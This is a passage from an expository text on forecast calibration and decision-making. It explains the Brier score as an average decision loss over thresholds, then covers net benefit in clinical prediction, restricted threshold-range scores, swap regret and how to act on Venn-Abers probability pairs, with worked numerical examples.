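If the event happens, each user whose threshold is above q has failed to act, at a cost of 1 − c, and the total is

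∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2.

Each total is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average decision loss over all thresholds. The hospital's correction lowers that average loss by 0.0109 per patient and therefore lowers the Brier score by 0.0218.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this result and trace a version of it to a 1966 paper by Allan Murphy. Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) gives the general form, in which nearly every proper score is a weighted average of the costs at different thresholds. The weights come from the score's weight function, described earlier for the tailored score. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that the log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 and suits users who often face them.

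If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, a user takes the wrong action only when their decision threshold c lies between p and q, and the mistake adds |p − c| to the expected loss. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average added loss is (q − p)²/2, so a forecaster with a lower expected Brier score on the same cases leads to better decisions on average.

Few users are in that position. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that the Brier score gives a threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 5%, even for someone who only uses one of them. Levinstein gives two examples of uneven needs. A homeowner buying fire insurance cares a great deal whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%, but not whether it is one in a million or one in ten million. Someone planning a picnic mostly needs to know whether rain is more likely than not. A user who knows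 their threshold c needs evidence about how well the probabilities support decisions at c. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) therefore proves one guarantee for its method's Brier score, which covers a threshold drawn at random, and a separate one for a threshold known in advance.

### A lower Brier score with worse decisions

Suppose a model sorts people into two groups of equal size, with true probabilities of 5% and 50%. Calibrator A corrects the model's predictions to 12% and 50%, and calibrator B corrects them to 5% and 35%.

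A is closer to the true probabilities, with a mean squared distance of 0.0025 compared with 0.0113 for B, and its expected Brier score is lower, at 0.151 compared with 0.160. But a user with a threshold of 10% does better with B. A overestimates the low-risk group's probability by 7 percentage points, which puts that group above the threshold, so the user acts on everyone. B's error of 15 points is in the high-risk group, which stays above the threshold, so the user still makes the best choice for both groups.

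| Threshold | Cost per 1,000 people with A | Cost with B | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 40% | 115 | 165 | 115 |

A user with a threshold of 40% should prefer A, and one with a threshold of 20% can use either. A has the better Brier score because B's error affects a wider range of thresholds and causes greater losses within that range, but this advantage does not help a user with a threshold of 10%.

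Replacing B with A would therefore lower the Brier score but make this user's decisions worse. A perfect correction can't make decisions worse, because the threshold rule picks the best action for each calibrated probability, whatever the user's costs. The risk arises when choosing between imperfect corrections, as an analyst with a finite calibration set must.

### The dispute in medicine

Medical statisticians have argued over whether the Brier score should influence which tests and models doctors use. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that it should not, and recommend net benefit instead:

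net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × c/(1 − c).

True positives are treated patients with the disease, false positives are treated patients without it, and n is the total number of patients. The factor c/(1 − c) converts needless treatments into the same units as correct ones. At a threshold of 5%, 19 needless treatments offset one correct treatment.

Their main example is a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing healthy nodes does relatively little harm, so a low threshold for removing nodes is appropriate. One test detects 95% of the patients with affected nodes but wrongly flags half of the others. A second detects 50% and wrongly flags 5%.

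| Option | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 |

The specific test has the best Brier score, even though treating everyone would be better than using it. Among 1,000 patients, the sensitive test finds 90 more true cases but leads to 360 more needless operations. At this threshold, those operations offset only 19 of the 90 cases, leaving a net gain of 71.

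These Brier scores treat a test result as a forecast of 0% or 100%, which is unfair to both tests. Assel and colleagues also replaced each result with the share of patients with that result who have the disease. The gap narrowed, but the more specific test still had the better score, 0.117 against 0.139.

In their other examples, they took a calibrated model with an AUC of 0.75 and made three miscalibrated versions by adding a constant to its log-odds. Platt scaling on log-odds could undo each shift exactly, so comparing each version with the original shows the effect of a perfect correction on decisions. The gains below are in net true positives per 1,000 patients.

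| Before correction | Fall in Brier score | Gain at 5% | Gain at 10% | Gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks too high | 0.032 | 1 | 8 | 29 |
| Risks too low | 0.015 | 11 | 25 | 30 |
| Risks much too low | 0.037 | 67 | 86 | 64 |

Correcting the first model lowers the Brier score twice as much as correcting the second, but at a threshold of 5% it brings only about a ninth as much benefit as correcting the second. This is because the first model, even before correction, leads doctors to treat nearly everyone, which is close to the best policy at such a low threshold. At 20%, the two corrections bring about the same benefit. All the gains are positive, as they must be for a perfect correction.

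Hoessly defends the Brier score as a measure of how close probabilities are to the truth, and argues that an analyst can assess their clinical consequences in a second step, for example with net benefit. He adds that net benefit isn't strictly proper, while Assel and colleagues call it a proper score. Both are right, because stating the true probability always gives the best expected net benefit, but so does any other forecast on the same side of the threshold c. Net benefit at one threshold therefore can't show whether a model would also suit a doctor with a different threshold.

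### Averaging over a plausible range

Flores and colleagues offer a compromise. They show that net benefit at a threshold equals the base rate minus the decision cost divided by 1 − c, so net benefit and the Brier score rest on the same costs. The Brier score's fault, in their view, is that it averages these costs over thresholds that no doctor would use. They propose averaging only over a plausible range from a to b:

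average cost = [E(Y − q′)² − E(Y − Y′)²] / (2(b − a)).

Here q′ is the forecast, raised to a if it was below a and lowered to b if it was above b, and Y′ is the outcome adjusted in the same way. The paper's main theorem leaves out the 2, which the proof in its appendix includes, but this doesn't affect comparisons between models. The adjustment works because a user with a threshold between a and b acts the same way on a forecast of b as on any higher forecast.

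With a range of 5% to 20%, calibrator A's forecasts become 12% and 20%, and B's become 5% and 20%. This removes B's large error but leaves A's, so B gets the better score. The restricted score also reverses the ranking of the two cancer tests, giving 0.12 for the sensitive test and 0.18 for the specific one.

Flores and colleagues then applied the restricted score to models of breast cancer risk. Doctors may prescribe tamoxifen to women at high risk, but recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. A standard boosted-tree model had a Brier score of 0.0263. A version trained with a decision threshold of 2% had a much worse Brier score, 0.0415, but its restricted score within the recommended range was 18% lower, 0.000545 against 0.000662. Flores and colleagues report no margin of error for these figures. Recalibrating the second version should remove most of the conflict between the two scores,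 since a good correction would lower its Brier score without harming decisions in the range.

The restricted score can't distinguish between forecasts below a, or between those above b, so it is unsuitable for checking probabilities that people will also use for other purposes. Someone also has to choose the range, and plotting the loss at every threshold helps with this. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes such a plot, the Brier curve, which shows the thresholds where poor calibration does the most harm. For the hospital, the curves before and after correction would differ only in the three ranges given earlier.

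### Users whose costs are unknown

A weather service or a software company may publish probabilities without knowing who will use them. Researchers measure the harm to such a user by swap regret, which is how much the user would have gained by taking the best action for each stated probability instead of trusting the probability. At a threshold of 30%, the hospital's uncorrected model has a swap regret of 30 per 1,000 patients, because the nurse should not have visited patients with a score of 40%. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that swap regret equals what a user would gain from perfect calibration.

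*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) starts from the result that forecasts are calibrated if and only if no user has any swap regret. When forecasts are calibrated, the threshold rule is optimal, so users who follow it have no swap regret. Miscalibrated forecasts leave some users with swap regret. For example, if the event follows a forecast of 40% only 20% of the time, any user with a threshold between 20% and 40% takes the wrong action.

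The loss from such a mistake is at most the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The average loss at any threshold therefore can't exceed the expected calibration error, measured without merging different forecasts into bins. For the hospital, this limit is 0.13 per patient. The actual loss is greatest, at 0.06, for a nurse with a threshold just under 40%, which is more than five times the average over all thresholds. Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) proposes judging forecasts by this kind of worst case. Their measure, the Calibration Decision Loss, is the largest swap regret across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

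The Brier score can't replace such a measure. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues prove in *U-Calibration* (2023) that optimizing forecasts for a single score, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee low regret for every user. They use a weaker kind of regret, which compares the user with someone who takes the same action every time. Forecasts can give every user low regret of this kind without being calibrated. With Calibrator A, for example, the user with a threshold of 10% acts on everyone. This is the best single policy, so the user has no regret of the weaker kind, but their loss is still 25 per 1,000 people higher than necessary. Someone who publishes corrected probabilities for unknown users should therefore check the calibration error as well as the Brier score, since the average loss can be small even when some users have a large one.

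### Acting on a Venn-Abers pair

Venn-Abers calibration gives two probabilities, and the user should act if both are above the threshold c and not act if both are below it. If c lies between them, one more calibration case with the same score could reverse the decision, so there is reason to wait or gather information if possible. The machine with the pair (0.41, 0.70) is a doubtful case for an engineer whose threshold is 50%, but an engineer whose threshold is 20% should act.

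The decision can be wrong even when both Venn-Abers probabilities are on the same side of the threshold c, because the gap between them is usually much smaller than the statistical error. In the earlier example with 999 calibration cases and a pair of (0.500, 0.501), the true share could easily be below a threshold of 49%.

A pair with one probability below c and the other above it doesn't always justify a delay either. Suppose the nurse's threshold c is 10%. If a patient's pair is (0.08, 0.12) and the right probability is somewhere in between, the wrong choice adds at most 0.02 to the expected cost, a fifth of the cost of a needless visit. If the pair is (0.05, 0.60) and the right probability is 60%, failing to visit adds 0.50, the cost of five needless visits. A delay is worthwhile for the second patient but probably not for the first.

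More calibration cases narrow the Venn-Abers pair but add no information about the individual patient. A telephone call might add some, and it can be worth making even when the pair is narrow. If a patient's probability of returning is known to be exactly 10%, visiting and not visiting have the same expected cost, 0.09, which is nine-tenths of the cost of a needless visit. A call that revealed whether the patient would return could save up to that amount.

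When the nurse has to decide at once, her decision can depend on how the pair is merged. Both merging rules described earlier pull the midpoint towards 50%, which favors action when the threshold is low. For the pair (0.02, 0.14), the midpoint is 8%, but the log-loss rule gives 12.5% and the Brier rule gives 13%. At a threshold of 10%, the nurse would visit this patient under either rule but not if she used the midpoint.
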